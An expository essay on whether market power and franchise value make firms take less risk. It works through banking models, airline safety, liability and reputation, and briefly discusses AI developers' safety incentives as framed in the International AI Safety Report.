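# Whether profitable market power makes firms behave more safely: banks, airlines and AI developers

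## The question and the terms it needs

The franchise-value hypothesis is the claim that a firm takes less risk when it has valuable future profits to lose. Those profits usually depend on limited competition, so if the hypothesis is right, more competition can make an industry less safe. Economists developed the idea to explain the behaviour of banks, and others have looked for a similar pattern in the accident records of airlines. It also bears on the AI policy question of whether a few developers with high profits would be more careful than many with low profits.

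### A puzzle in American banking

Since the 1930s the US government has insured bank deposits through the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). For decades banks paid for this insurance at a fixed rate per dollar of deposits, so a bank that lent to speculative property developers paid no more than a cautious one. Insured depositors had little reason to care how risky their bank was, since the FDIC would repay them if it failed. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because someone else covers the loss. They warned about it for years, as the Minneapolis Fed recalled in *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* (1989), but so few banks failed that the warnings had no effect.

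Michael Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, asked why deposit insurance seemed to work remarkably well for most of fifty years, even though it had tempted banks to gamble from the start. From 1945 to 1974 an average of three to six insured banks closed each year, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Ten closed in 1980, 42 in 1982, 120 in 1985 and 200 in 1988. The cost to the insurer rose even faster. According to *A Costly Evolution*, the FDIC's history of the years 1971 to 1991, annual losses averaged less than 0.005 percent of insured deposits before 1980 and nearly 0.16 percent from 1980 to 1991. By the end of 1991 the insurance fund had a negative balance of $7 billion.

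Keeley's answer was competition. Before the 1970s, according to *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan 1996), the law in effect stopped bank holding companies from operating across state lines, and about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their borders. From the mid-1970s the states lifted most of these limits. Meanwhile, money market funds, which could pay savers market interest rates when banks could not, grew from almost nothing to 36 percent of the size of comparable bank deposits by 1981. On Keeley's account, a bank's charter (its licence to operate) lost value as rivals moved in, and banks with less to lose bought riskier assets and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. He tested this on 85 large bank holding companies, and the *American Economic Review* published the paper two years later (Keeley 1990).

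The timing fits, but much else happened in the same years. The FDIC history also lists sharp swings in interest rates, the collapse of farm and oil prices, and a series of regional property slumps among the causes. In 1980 Congress raised the insured amount per account from $40,000 to $100,000, which would have made depositors less vigilant with or without new competitors. The record of the failed banks supports only half of Keeley's account. They had generally made riskier loans than the survivors, as he would expect, but they had not generally been short of capital in the years before their region's recession.

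### The hypothesis and its main rival

A bank that can expect years of high profits owns a valuable asset, its franchise, that does not appear on its balance sheet. The San Francisco Fed (2024), in a note on the bank failures of 2023, points out that the franchise becomes worthless when a bank fails. Owners considering a gamble must therefore weigh this loss against the possible gain. Demsetz and colleagues imagine a bank with little capital and no franchise, whose owners lend to a risky start-up because they have almost nothing to lose. The start-up succeeds and becomes a profitable long-term customer, which gives the owners a reason to lend cautiously and build up capital. Corbae and Levine, in *Competition, Stability and Efficiency in Financial Markets*, note that policymakers often take this reasoning to imply a trade-off, in which competition makes banks more efficient but also more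 fragile.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that the effect can run the other way, with banks becoming riskier as their markets become more concentrated. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and a business that pays more interest is more likely to default. The business may also choose riskier projects, since safe ones no longer earn enough to cover the interest. Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2017), in *Bank competition and financial stability*, call this the competition-stability view and the opposing position the competition-fragility view. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now leans towards the competition-stability view, provided that regulators also impose sound safety rules on banks.

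Market power might make bankers more careful and their borrowers more reckless at the same time, and only evidence can settle which effect is larger. The effect on borrowers is specific to lending. When an airline or an AI developer charges high prices, it does not risk losses from customers being pushed towards bankruptcy, so the case against the hypothesis in those industries has to rest on something else.

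### Profit, power and prizes

A ferry company can illustrate most of the terms in this debate. Suppose it holds the only licence to sail to an island. It sells a million tickets a year at $10 each, and its costs are $6 per passenger, including a normal return on the money invested in its boats. The other $4 million a year is *rent*, which is profit above what the company would earn in a fully competitive market. Its *franchise value*, which banking economists also call charter value, is the present value of the rents it will earn if it stays in business. If the rent continues for ever and investors discount future money at 10 percent a year, the franchise is worth $40 million.

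*Market power* is the ability to hold a price above cost without losing customers to rivals. The ferry company has it because islanders who dislike the fare have no other boat to take. *Concentration* is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales. If three ferry companies shared the route, the market would be highly concentrated whether they all charged $10 or competition lowered the fare to $6.

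The owners put $5 million into the company. *Limited liability* means that they can lose no more than that, even if a sinking does $200 million of damage. A firm whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause is *judgment-proof*, since victims cannot collect in full the damages a court awards. The owners might then be tempted into *risk-shifting*, or taking gambles whose gains go to them and whose losses fall partly on others. They could skip hull inspections, for instance, and keep the savings while passengers bear most of the danger. If a wreck spilled fuel and ruined the island's fishery, and the company never paid the fishermen, their loss would be an *external harm*. The hypothesis depends on a sinking also costing the owners their $40 million franchise. That potential loss gives them a strong reason to inspect the hull, though it is far smaller than the possible damage.

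The island's government may be unwilling to let its only ferry company fail, and lenders may count on a rescue that nobody has formally promised. This expectation is an *implicit guarantee*. The government may also offer a thirty-year monopoly to whichever company first runs a high-speed service. This is a *winner-take-all prize*, and even a company with no rents might launch an untested boat to win it.

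A company's profit this year, its market power and its hope of a future prize are different things, and they can have opposing effects on how safely it behaves. A profitable year may be luck, and market power may bring little profit if the company is badly run. A company stands to lose a rent that it already earns, but it still has to win a future prize. Much of the confusion about whether profitable firms are safer comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

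### How researchers measure them

Nobody can observe franchise value directly, so bank researchers usually estimate it with *Tobin's q*, the market value of a firm's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them. In practice, following Keeley, Demsetz and colleagues calculate

q = (market value of shares + book value of debts) / (book value of assets − goodwill)

where goodwill is the premium that a firm paid over book value for businesses it bought. If the top line is $520 million and the bottom line $500 million, q is 1.04 and the franchise is worth $20 million, or 4 percent of the assets. The ratio has a serious limitation for the present question. A share price reflects every profit that investors expect, including the value of a likely government rescue or a prize that the firm has yet to win. A high q is therefore not proof of safe, established rents.

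Franchise value can also change with interest rates, even when competition stays the same. Pancaro, Passantino and Pietsch (2025), in *The deposit franchise value of euro area banks*, estimated the value of cheap, stable deposits to 88 large banks. When interest rates were very low, the value was negative for virtually all of them, because they earned too little on deposits to cover the cost of branches and staff. It turned positive once rates rose.

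For market power the usual measure is the *Lerner index*:

L = (price − marginal cost) / price

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The index is zero when price equals marginal cost and approaches one as the gap widens. A firm with a high index can still lose money. A software company that sells 10 million subscriptions at $10 each, and spends $1 to serve each one, has a Lerner index of 0.9. If it spent $120 million developing the product, it has lost $30 million.

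The *Herfindahl index* measures concentration. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal firms score 0.1. It is risky to use the index as a measure of market power as well, although people often do. The following invented case shows why.

| Market | Firms | Herfindahl index | Price | Marginal cost | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An air route | 2, each with half the sales | 0.50 | $102 | $100 | 0.02 |
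| Country vets | 20, each with a twentieth of the sales | 0.05 | $150 | $100 | 0.33 |

The two airlines fly the same aircraft at the same times, and travellers book whichever is cheaper, so neither can charge much above cost. Each of the twenty vets is the only one in town, and few people will drive a sick animal fifty miles to save $20. The airline route is ten times as concentrated as the veterinary market, but its margin is a small fraction of the vets'. An economist could reasonably treat each town as a separate market with a Herfindahl index of 1, so the index is only as good as the market boundary used to calculate it. American banking before deregulation was somewhat similar, with many banks nationally but legal barriers around each local market. Still, concentration and franchise value often go together in practice. Pancaro and colleagues found higher deposit franchise values in the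 concentrated banking markets of Greece and Cyprus than in those of Germany, France and Austria.

Finally, researchers need a measure of risk. Many bank studies use the *Z-score*:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

The Z-score measures how far a bank is from insolvency. A bank that earns 1 percent on its assets, holds capital of 9 percent and has returns with a standard deviation of 2 percent scores 5, so its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. The numerator includes profit, so if two banks hold equal capital and have equally variable returns, the more profitable one scores as safer. The Z-score also covers only danger to the bank and leaves out harm to outsiders, which matters more for an aircraft or an AI system than for a loan.

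### From airlines to AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) uses airlines as a reason to expect that AI developers will spend too little on safety. It was written to inform governments by 96 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Training a leading AI model is expensive and running it is cheap: they put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million and a single query at a few cents. They argue that the leader in such a market can quickly take most of the customers, so a developer has a strong incentive to cut back on testing if that would put it ahead. More generally, they write, firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects (where a product becomes more useful as more people use it). Their example is early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins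 sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. They cite *Fear of Flying?*, a 1992 review by the economist Nancy Rose.

The experts acknowledged that there was a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and that fear for its reputation might make a company more careful than short-term competition would suggest. They also said that a developer too important to fail might take more risk. But their main argument combines two different reasons a firm might neglect safety. It may have little profit to protect, as in the airline example, or it may be racing to lead the market. Higher margins might fix the first problem without affecting the second. High fixed costs also don't establish that AI developers have thin margins, since a company with the same cost structure and few rivals could be very profitable.

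Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, and its discussion of market failures mentions neither airlines nor thin margins. It puts more weight on external harm. When an AI system produces sexual images of people without their consent, for example, the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer. The edition keeps the argument about competition but states it in terms of time, so that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work in the long run. Neither the external harm nor the pressure to release quickly depends on a developer being poor. A company with large rents may also release a model early if it believes it would lose them by waiting.

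## Theory: why rents should make a firm careful

### A gamble with borrowed money

Suppose a firm borrows 8 at no interest and can invest it in either of two projects. The safe project pays 10 for certain. The risky project pays 14 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, or 8.4 on average. A firm without debts would earn more on average from the safe project.

The calculation is different for the owners of the indebted firm, because limited liability protects them. The safe project leaves them 2 after they repay the 8. The risky project leaves them 6 if it succeeds, and if it fails they lose nothing, since none of the money was theirs. On average they make 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so they prefer the risky project. The lenders' average repayment falls from 8 to 4.8. Of the 3.2 they lose, 1.6 goes to the owners and the other 1.6 goes to no one, because the risky project returns that much less on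 average than the safe one.

Lenders who expected the gamble would charge more. To get back 8 on average, they would have to demand 13.33 whenever the gamble succeeded, which would leave the owners an average of only 0.4. The owners would then want a way to commit to the safe project so that they could borrow on the old terms. Insured depositors have no reason to charge more, so a bank's owners are still tempted to gamble.

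Now give the firm a franchise worth V, which the owners keep if the firm survives and lose if it fails. The safe project is worth 2 + V to them and the risky one 3.6 + 0.6V. They choose the safe project when

2 + V > 3.6 + 0.6V, or 0.4V > 1.6, or V > 4.

In the middle version, owners who gamble gain 1.6 from the gamble itself and can expect to lose 0.4V in franchise value.

| Franchise value V | Safe project, value to owners | Risky project, value to owners | Owners' choice |
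|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.6 | Risky |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | Risky |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 12 | 9.6 | Safe |

The owners' own money has the same effect. If they supply k of the 8 themselves, the firm owes only 8 − k, and they choose the safe project when k + V > 4. A firm with a franchise worth 3 needs just over 1 in capital, and a firm with no franchise needs just over 4. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) describes franchise value as intangible capital that can substitute for tangible capital.

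### From a fixed charter to a stream of profits

Early models of insured banks left out V, so they predicted that banks would always exploit the insurer. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, added the charter that a bank loses when it becomes insolvent. He found that a bank's best strategy could then be either extremely cautious or extremely risky, and that the risky strategy was more likely to be best as the charter lost value. He warned that deregulation, by making entry easier, could lead to more insolvencies. Keeley later built a similar one-period model, in which market power lets banks make loans worth more than they cost.

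Ritchken, Thomson and colleagues (1991), in *On Flexibility, Capital Structure, and Investment Decisions for the Insured Bank*, compared a bank's deposit insurance and charter to options. Deposit insurance is like a put option because it lets the bank pass losses to the insurer, so it is worth most when the bank is risky. The charter is like a call option because it pays off only if the bank passes its next audit, so it is worth most when the bank is safe. If the bank must choose its level of risk once and keep it until the audit, it chooses either the highest or the lowest level.

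The choice can be less extreme if the bank can change its investments before the audit. In their example, a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 99 and a charter worth about 6, and a risky asset rises or falls by 20 percent in each of two periods. The bank does best by putting seven-eighths of its assets at risk in the first period. If the bet wins, the bank stops gambling. If it loses, the assets fall to 82.5, and the bank stakes everything on a second bet. A win would bring the assets back to 99, just enough to cover deposits. A valuable charter can thus make a bank more careful after a gain without stopping it from gambling after a loss.

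In all of these models the value of the charter came from outside. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, derived it from the bank's own future profits:

v = Π + Φv / (1 + r)

Here v is the value of an open bank, Π its expected profit this period, Φ the probability that it stays solvent and r the interest rate. The bank chooses its deposits, capital and risk to make v as large as possible. Under perfect competition Π and v are both zero, so the threat of closure has no effect. A bank with enough market power over its depositors takes no risk. When v is below a critical value, the bank jumps to the most risk and the least capital that regulators allow.

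In the base example, a small fall in profit can lead the owners to switch from the safe project to the gamble. Suppose the firm faces the same choice every year, and its owners put in no money and discount the future at 10 percent a year. If the firm must repay 9.4 for its funds, the safe project earns 0.6 a year, so the franchise is worth 6 and the owners choose safety. If competition for funds raises the repayment to 9.5, the yearly profit falls to 0.5 and the franchise to 5. The owners then gamble, because the gamble is worth 5.7 to them and the safe project 5.5. Less patient owners need a larger profit to stay careful. If they discounted the future at 50 percent a year, they would need more than 2 a year.

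Suarez suggested that this might explain why so many American savings institutions failed after decades of stability. Competition, deregulation and higher interest rates could have eroded the value of their charters for years before their behaviour changed. Share prices can also be a misleading warning in the model, because when regulators relax the limits on risk, gambling becomes more valuable, and a bank's market value can rise just as the bank becomes unsafe.

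Market power can also make a bank safer even when it has no future profits to protect. *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) models two banks that compete for deposits over a single period. A bank fails if its investments return less than it promised depositors. Intense competition pushes up the promised rates, so a smaller shortfall in returns is enough to make the bank fail. This effect comes from the bank's current margin rather than the expected future profits on which the franchise-value argument depends.

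### Capital requirements and deposit-rate ceilings

If competition removes V, regulators could apparently make up for it by requiring more capital. Hellmann and colleagues argued that this is costly and may not always work. In their model banks first compete for deposits by offering interest rates, then choose between a prudent and a gambling asset. They choose the prudent asset when

one-period gain from gambling ≤ probability of failure × discounted franchise value

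which is the condition 1.6 ≤ 0.4V from the base example, with V discounted to the present.

A capital requirement puts more of the owners' money at risk, which discourages gambling. But it also reduces the bank's franchise value, because shareholders expect a higher return than prudent lending earns, so holding capital costs the bank money every year. Suppose each unit of capital costs the firm in the base example 0.05 a year. If the owners discount the future at 10 percent, a unit of required capital adds 1 to k and subtracts 0.5 from V, so they have more to lose by gambling. If they discount at 4 percent, it subtracts 1.25 from V, and they have less to lose. Hellmann and colleagues likewise found that the loss of franchise value outweighs the extra money at risk when banks are sufficiently farsighted.

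Even so, a high enough requirement does stop gambling in their basic model, though they object that it has to be wastefully high. A bank that plans to gamble expects a larger margin on each deposit, so it will offer a higher rate to draw deposits away from its rivals, and the requirement must be strict enough to make that unprofitable too. Capital requirements could fail outright only in an extended version of their model, where a stricter requirement makes all banks compete for scarce capital and drives up its price. If this effect is strong enough, raising the requirement can never make banks more prudent.

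Hellmann and colleagues proposed limiting the interest that banks may pay on deposits. A low ceiling raises every bank's profits and therefore its franchise value. A higher ceiling can work without affecting prudent banks if it is above the rate they pay but below the rate a gambling bank would offer. Restricting the number of banks also raises franchise values, but they considered it a poorer tool because each bank could still outbid the others for deposits.

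Regulation Q, issued in 1933, limited the interest US banks could pay on deposits for more than fifty years. From the mid-1960s, according to Esteves (2020), the ceilings were permanently below what banks would otherwise have paid. Banks competed with free toasters and new branches instead, which used up some of the profit the ceilings protected. After the 1973 oil shock, inflation was higher than the ceiling, so savers lost money in real terms and had good reason to go elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues acknowledged these problems and proposed tying the ceiling to the yield on government debt so it would move with the market.

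The main reply came from Repullo (2002), in *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking*. He placed n banks around a circle, with depositors spread evenly between them, and gave each bank market power by making travel costly. If μ is the cost of travelling all the way round and ρ the return that shareholders require, a prudent bank's franchise is worth

V = μ / (ρn²).

Doubling the number of banks cuts each one's franchise value to a quarter, since each has half the customers and earns half the margin on them. Franchise value does not depend on how much capital regulators require, because all banks respond to a higher requirement by paying lower deposit rates, which passes the whole cost to depositors. The higher requirement still puts more of the owners' money at risk, so gambling becomes less attractive. In this model, a high enough capital requirement always makes prudent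 banking possible.

In Repullo's model, depositors have nowhere else to put their savings, so they cannot escape the lower rates. American savers in the 1970s could move to money market funds, and banks facing that threat would probably have had to absorb part of the cost. The size of the capital requirement is also a difficulty. Repullo illustrates the model with a prudent return of 10 percent, a required return on capital of 20 percent, and a gamble that returns 20 percent four times in five and loses everything otherwise. By his formulas, as competition drives margins towards zero, the required capital approaches half the value of deposits. A deposit-rate ceiling of about 3.3 percent would have the same effect, but if the successful gamble returned more than 25 percent, the ceiling would have to be below zero. He preferred to require capital only against risky assets, which would not burden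 prudent banks, provided regulators could tell which assets were risky.

The two sides disagree about capital rules, but they agree that rents encourage prudence. Repullo adds that a bank's behaviour may depend on what it expects of its rivals. All banks gamble when margins are thin, and none do when margins are wide. At margins in between, either outcome can persist, because gambling banks bid up deposit rates until a prudent bank's profits are too small to be worth protecting.

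### Reputation as a bond

Outside banking, customers can take away a firm's franchise without help from a regulator. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) considered a seller whose customers discover a product's quality only after buying it. The seller can always cheat them once, and will stay honest only if it charges more than its costs, so that losing future sales would mean losing profit.

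Suppose a sound ladder costs $100 to make and a weak one $60, and buyers take a year to find out which kind they have. A firm that switches to weak ladders saves $40 on each one for a year, then loses all its customers. If it discounts the future at 10 percent, earning a $4 premium over cost on a ladder every year from then on is worth $40 today, so it needs a price of at least $104 to stay honest. At the fully competitive price of $100, it would cheat. The premium acts as a bond that the firm forfeits if it breaks its promise. The premium must be much larger if buyers are slower to find out, about $64 if it takes them ten years.

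A firm can have a valuable franchise without a monopoly, even though a premium should attract new firms that would compete it away. Klein and Leffler argued that firms compete by spending money on things such as advertising and expensive shopfronts, which become worthless if customers leave. In Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), new firms sell good products at a loss until buyers trust them, and the later premium repays that loss. Such a firm may earn no more than a normal return over its whole life, but once it has built its reputation it has something to lose. Hellmann and colleagues similarly noted that banks can keep their franchises under free entry if the cost of setting up, or a licence fee, is high enough.

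More competition may weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews models in which a firm's reputation makes up for what buyers cannot see about a product's safety. Reputation generally did this less well when there were more firms or their products were more alike. In other models, however, firms with similar products competed for customers by making their products safer, sometimes to excess.

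### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Customers can punish a firm that hurts them, but the victims of an oil spill may never have bought anything from the company responsible, so they have to rely on the courts. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that a firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to take care, because it ignores the part it could never pay for.

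The ferry company from the previous section had $5 million of assets and a franchise worth $40 million, and a sinking would do $200 million of damage. Suppose a yearly hull inspection reduces the chance of a sinking by one percentage point. It prevents $2 million of expected damage, but it saves the owners only $50,000 if their assets are all they can lose. If a sinking would also destroy the franchise, the inspection saves them $450,000. They would then pay $300,000 for an inspection they would otherwise have skipped. They would still refuse to pay $1 million, although the inspection would be worth that to society. Franchise value narrows the gap that Shavell identified, but closes it only if the owners' potential loss is as large as the damage.

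According to Trout, studies of environmental damage provide strong evidence that firms do behave this way. The economist Randolph Beard described an offsetting effect in 1990. Money that a nearly bankrupt firm spends on safety would otherwise go to its victims after an accident, so in effect the victims pay for some of its precautions. But the effect is small when accidents are rare, so it offers little protection against disasters.

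### What the argument requires

Harm does not always cost a firm its whole franchise. A more general version of the condition for choosing safety is

added chance of harm × chance that it is traced to the firm × share of V then lost × V > gain from the risk.

In the base example the figures are 0.4 × 1 × 1 × V > 1.6, so V must exceed 4. If there were only an even chance of tracing the harm, and the firm would then lose only half its franchise, V would have to exceed 16. The argument therefore depends on four conditions:

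- Someone must detect the harm and trace it to the firm, while the owners still have rents to lose. A bank that cannot repay its depositors is easy to identify, but a factory whose waste causes cancer twenty years later may not be.
- The harm must destroy the rents. Suarez found that the threat of closure can lose its force if owners may keep a failed bank by covering its losses. They would then pay 1 to make good a shortfall of 1, and keep a charter worth 10. A government rescue can have a similar effect.
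- The rents must not depend on the risky activity. If the firm in the base example could keep its franchise only by choosing the risky project, safety would be worth 2 and risk 3.6 + 0.6V, and a larger V would make the gamble more attractive. The same problem arises when the rent is a prize for taking the risk.
- The people who decide must own the rents. A manager who receives a tenth of this year's profit and nothing later expects 0.2 from the safe project and 0.36 from the risky one, whatever the franchise is worth to the shareholders.

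External harm often fails the first two conditions. Suppose a cheaper process saves a factory 1 and does 50 of damage to its neighbours, who never learn the cause. The factory is worth V to its owners if it keeps the old process and V + 1 if it changes, so they gain by changing whether V is 4 or 4,000. The banks in Matutes and Vives' model likewise ignore the damage their failure does to the rest of the financial system. Even when insurers charge each bank for its own risk, intense competition can push deposit rates too high, because the premium covers depositors' losses but not the harm to everyone else.

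## Theory: why rents may fail to make a firm careful

### Borrowers who gamble

In the models of Hellmann and colleagues and of Repullo, a bank chooses how risky its own investments are. But most of a real bank's assets are loans, and the borrowers decide what to do with the money. Boyd and de Nicoló instead model banks that compete for loans as well as deposits, with each borrower choosing how risky its project will be.

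Suppose a builder borrows 100 and puts in no money of its own. It can build houses, which will certainly sell for 146, or a hotel, which will be worth 150 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. If the bank has rivals nearby and charges 5 percent, the builder owes 105. The houses would leave it 41 and the hotel an average of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so it builds the houses. A bank without rivals might charge 25 percent. The houses would then leave the builder 21 and the hotel an average of 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so it builds the hotel. The builder prefers the hotel whenever it owes more than 110. This is the same gamble as in the base example, except that the bank is now the lender and loses money if the hotel fails.

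The bank may charge 25 percent even if it foresees all this, because it collects 112.5 on average from the hotel and could never get more than 110 from the houses. A profitable bank can therefore have riskier loans without its managers being reckless.

This result mattered for policy because regulators had drawn the opposite conclusion from earlier theory. De Nicolo and Boyd (2003) complained in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* that the earlier work had encouraged mergers as a response to unstable banks. If borrowers behave like the builder, such mergers could make banks less stable. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007) later let banks in their model hold a riskless asset alongside their loans, in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, and competition still made the banks less likely to fail.

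The model's weak point is that the bank does little after setting its interest rate. A real bank can refuse to finance the hotel, ask for collateral or watch how the builder spends the money. The economist Wolf Wagner showed in 2010 that the result may reverse if banks also control the risk of their loans.

### Riskier loans in a safer bank

Boyd and de Nicoló also assumed that all the borrowers' projects succeed or fail together, so when the hotels fail, no other loans are paying interest to cover the loss. In practice some borrowers default while others pay. In 2010 Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out that in this case lower loan rates reduce defaults, because borrowers choose safer projects, but also reduce what the bank earns from those who repay, which it needs to cover its losses.

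An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A bank takes 100 in deposits, lends the money to many small firms, and must later repay depositors 102. Firms that default repay nothing. The bank has no capital, so it survives a slump only if the other firms repay at least 102 in total.

| Banks in the market | Loan rate | Borrowers who default in a slump | Defaults the bank can absorb | Result |
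|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 25% | 20% | 18.4% | Fails |
| Several | 15% | 8% | 11.3% | Survives |
| Many | 5% | 6% | 2.9% | Fails |

The first rivals to enter the market lower the rate from a level at which many firms were gambling, and defaults fall sharply. By the time the rate reaches 15 percent, most firms have chosen safe projects, so a further cut prevents few defaults and removes most of the bank's margin. As the number of banks grows, the risk of failure therefore falls and then rises, and Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that this U-shape generally holds in their model.

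A U-shape is hard to use to guide policy because a regulator would have to know which side of the bottom a market is on. It could also explain why studies of different countries reach opposite conclusions, but a theory that fits either finding is difficult to refute. The effect on income, unlike the effect on borrowers, also applies outside banking, because any firm with a wide margin can survive a larger loss.

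### Careful banks that fail anyway

If a wide margin protects a firm from failure, it may also make the firm less careful. Arping (2019), in *Competition and risk taking in banking*, built a model around this possibility. In Hellmann and colleagues' model a gamble either pays off or fails, and a prudent bank is safe. Arping let returns take any value in a range, so that even a prudent bank can fail in a bad enough year. The working version, *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (2014), gives the details. For each dollar of deposits,

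chance of failure = (1 − s − K) / (m × A)

where s is the bank's market power, measured by how much less it can pay depositors than the money market would, and K is its capital. A is the most its risky assets could be worth today. The bank chooses m, its prudence, which stands for things like checking borrowers and keeping up lending standards.

More market power affects a bank's prudence in three ways. The bank owes its depositors less, so its owners bear more of any loss and have more reason to be careful. Its future profits are also larger, so it has more to lose by failing, which is the usual franchise-value effect. But it is less likely to fail however it behaves, so being careful does less to reduce its risk of failure.

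The last effect can outweigh the others. Suppose being careful doubles m, which halves the chance of failure, and that it costs the owners 0.7. This example ignores its effect on ordinary profits.

| Bank | Franchise value | Chance of failure if careless | Chance of failure if careful | Expected franchise loss avoided | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin margins | 10 | 20% | 10% | 1.0 | Careful |
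| Wide margins | 50 | 2% | 1% | 0.5 | Careless |

The bank with wide margins has five times as much to lose and takes less care. It is still much safer, with a 2 percent chance of failure compared with 10 percent for the other bank. In Arping's model, competition always makes a bank more likely to fail, even when it makes the bank more prudent. A bank with more market power takes extra risk only because failure has become less likely. If the extra risk cancelled out that improvement, the bank would have no reason to take it.

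The effect of competition on a bank's risk-taking depends on its balance sheet. When competition increases, banks with little debt relative to their assets take less risk, while weaker banks may take more. Market power also affects how much capital a bank chooses to hold. A highly profitable bank builds up more than the rules require to protect its charter, while a bank with thin margins holds as little as it can.

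A regulator who sees loans becoming safer could therefore wrongly conclude that the banks are becoming safer too. A low failure rate also does not prove that bankers are careful, because a bank can improve its Z-score by earning more while lowering its lending standards.

The chance that a bank will fail matters most to depositors and taxpayers. People whom a firm might injure depend on its care, because a wide profit margin does not itself prevent accidents. Whether Arping's argument applies to firms that could injure people depends on what an accident would do to the firm. An airline may become complacent in the same way if its wide margin would let it survive a crash that would bankrupt a poorer rival. But if any serious crash would destroy either airline, the margin offers no protection, and the airline with more franchise value has the stronger reason to be careful.

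### Profit as a means to gamble

A profitable firm can also borrow more. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, start from the 2008 losses of some very profitable institutions. The Swiss bank UBS had a wealth-management business that earned a stable return of more than 30 percent on its allocated capital. Within two years UBS built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, which insure against default on a debt, and in 2008 it lost over $50 billion and needed a rescue. The insurer AIG, which had the highest possible credit rating, began selling such insurance on mortgage-related securities in 2005 and lost over $100 billion in 2008. Martynova et al. point out that both firms' high profits had come from the safer parts of their business.

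Earlier models assumed that a bank chooses how risky its portfolio is but not how large. In Martynova and colleagues' model, the bank chooses both. It has a safe core business that it cannot expand, such as lending to long-standing customers, but it can borrow to make side investments. Lenders will lend only if the owners would earn more by running the bank properly than by taking a fraction of its assets and leaving. A more profitable core business gives the owners more reason to stay, so lenders will lend the bank more.

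The following figures satisfy the conditions of their model. A bank has borrowed 100 for its core business from insured depositors, who charge no interest. It can also borrow from new lenders to make side investments, buying either safe securities that return 1 percent or risky ones that return 10 percent nine times in ten and otherwise become worthless. The new lenders would recover half their money if the bank failed, and the owners could make off with a tenth of the bank's assets. Each 100 of risky securities is worth 3 more to the owners than 100 of safe ones, after the interest that the new lenders charge and before counting any effect on the core business. But if the gamble were large enough, the owners would also lose the core profit one time in ten.

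| Core profit | Expected loss of core profit | Smallest gamble worth making | Most the bank can borrow to gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 40 | 13 | Safe |
| 20 | 2.0 | 67 | 133 | Risky |

The franchise-value effect appears in the third column, where the more profitable bank needs a larger gamble to make up for what it might lose. But the borrowing limit rises much faster, from 13 to 133. Martynova and colleagues proved that in their model the effect on borrowing always outweighs the franchise-value effect, so higher core profits widen the range of conditions in which a bank gambles. The effect on borrowing is stronger when lenders are less strict and when the new debt is repaid before the old. Repaying the new debt first leaves earlier creditors with more of the loss, so the new lenders charge less.

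In one extension of the model, the bank can work harder to make its core business succeed. Access to the gamble makes it work harder, because nobody will lend it money to gamble with unless that business succeeds. In this model, the same owners choose both careful lending and reckless trading because both are profitable. Some economists have instead explained this mixture as a clash between two cultures inside one bank.

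Martynova and colleagues chose UBS and AIG because both had failed, so the two cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. The result also depends on creditors being unable to charge a higher interest rate once the bank decides to gamble. It concerns current profit from any source, so it applies equally to a monopoly and an unusually well-run competitive firm.

### Managers and the quiet life

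All these models assume that the people who run a firm own it, but in large companies they usually don't. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large public American firms in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of their company. A manager with such a small stake might use the firm's rents to make life easier instead of protecting them for shareholders. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. Economists call the resulting waste and lack of effort *slack*.

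Bertrand and Mullainathan studied whether managers became slack after thirty US states passed laws between 1985 and 1991 that made hostile takeovers harder. A bidder that bought a large stake without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before it could merge with the company or sell off its assets. Managers therefore had less reason to fear that a bidder would replace them. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare a New York factory whose owner was protected with one whose owner was not. In protected companies, wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. They seemed more interested in avoiding difficult decisions than in expanding their companies.

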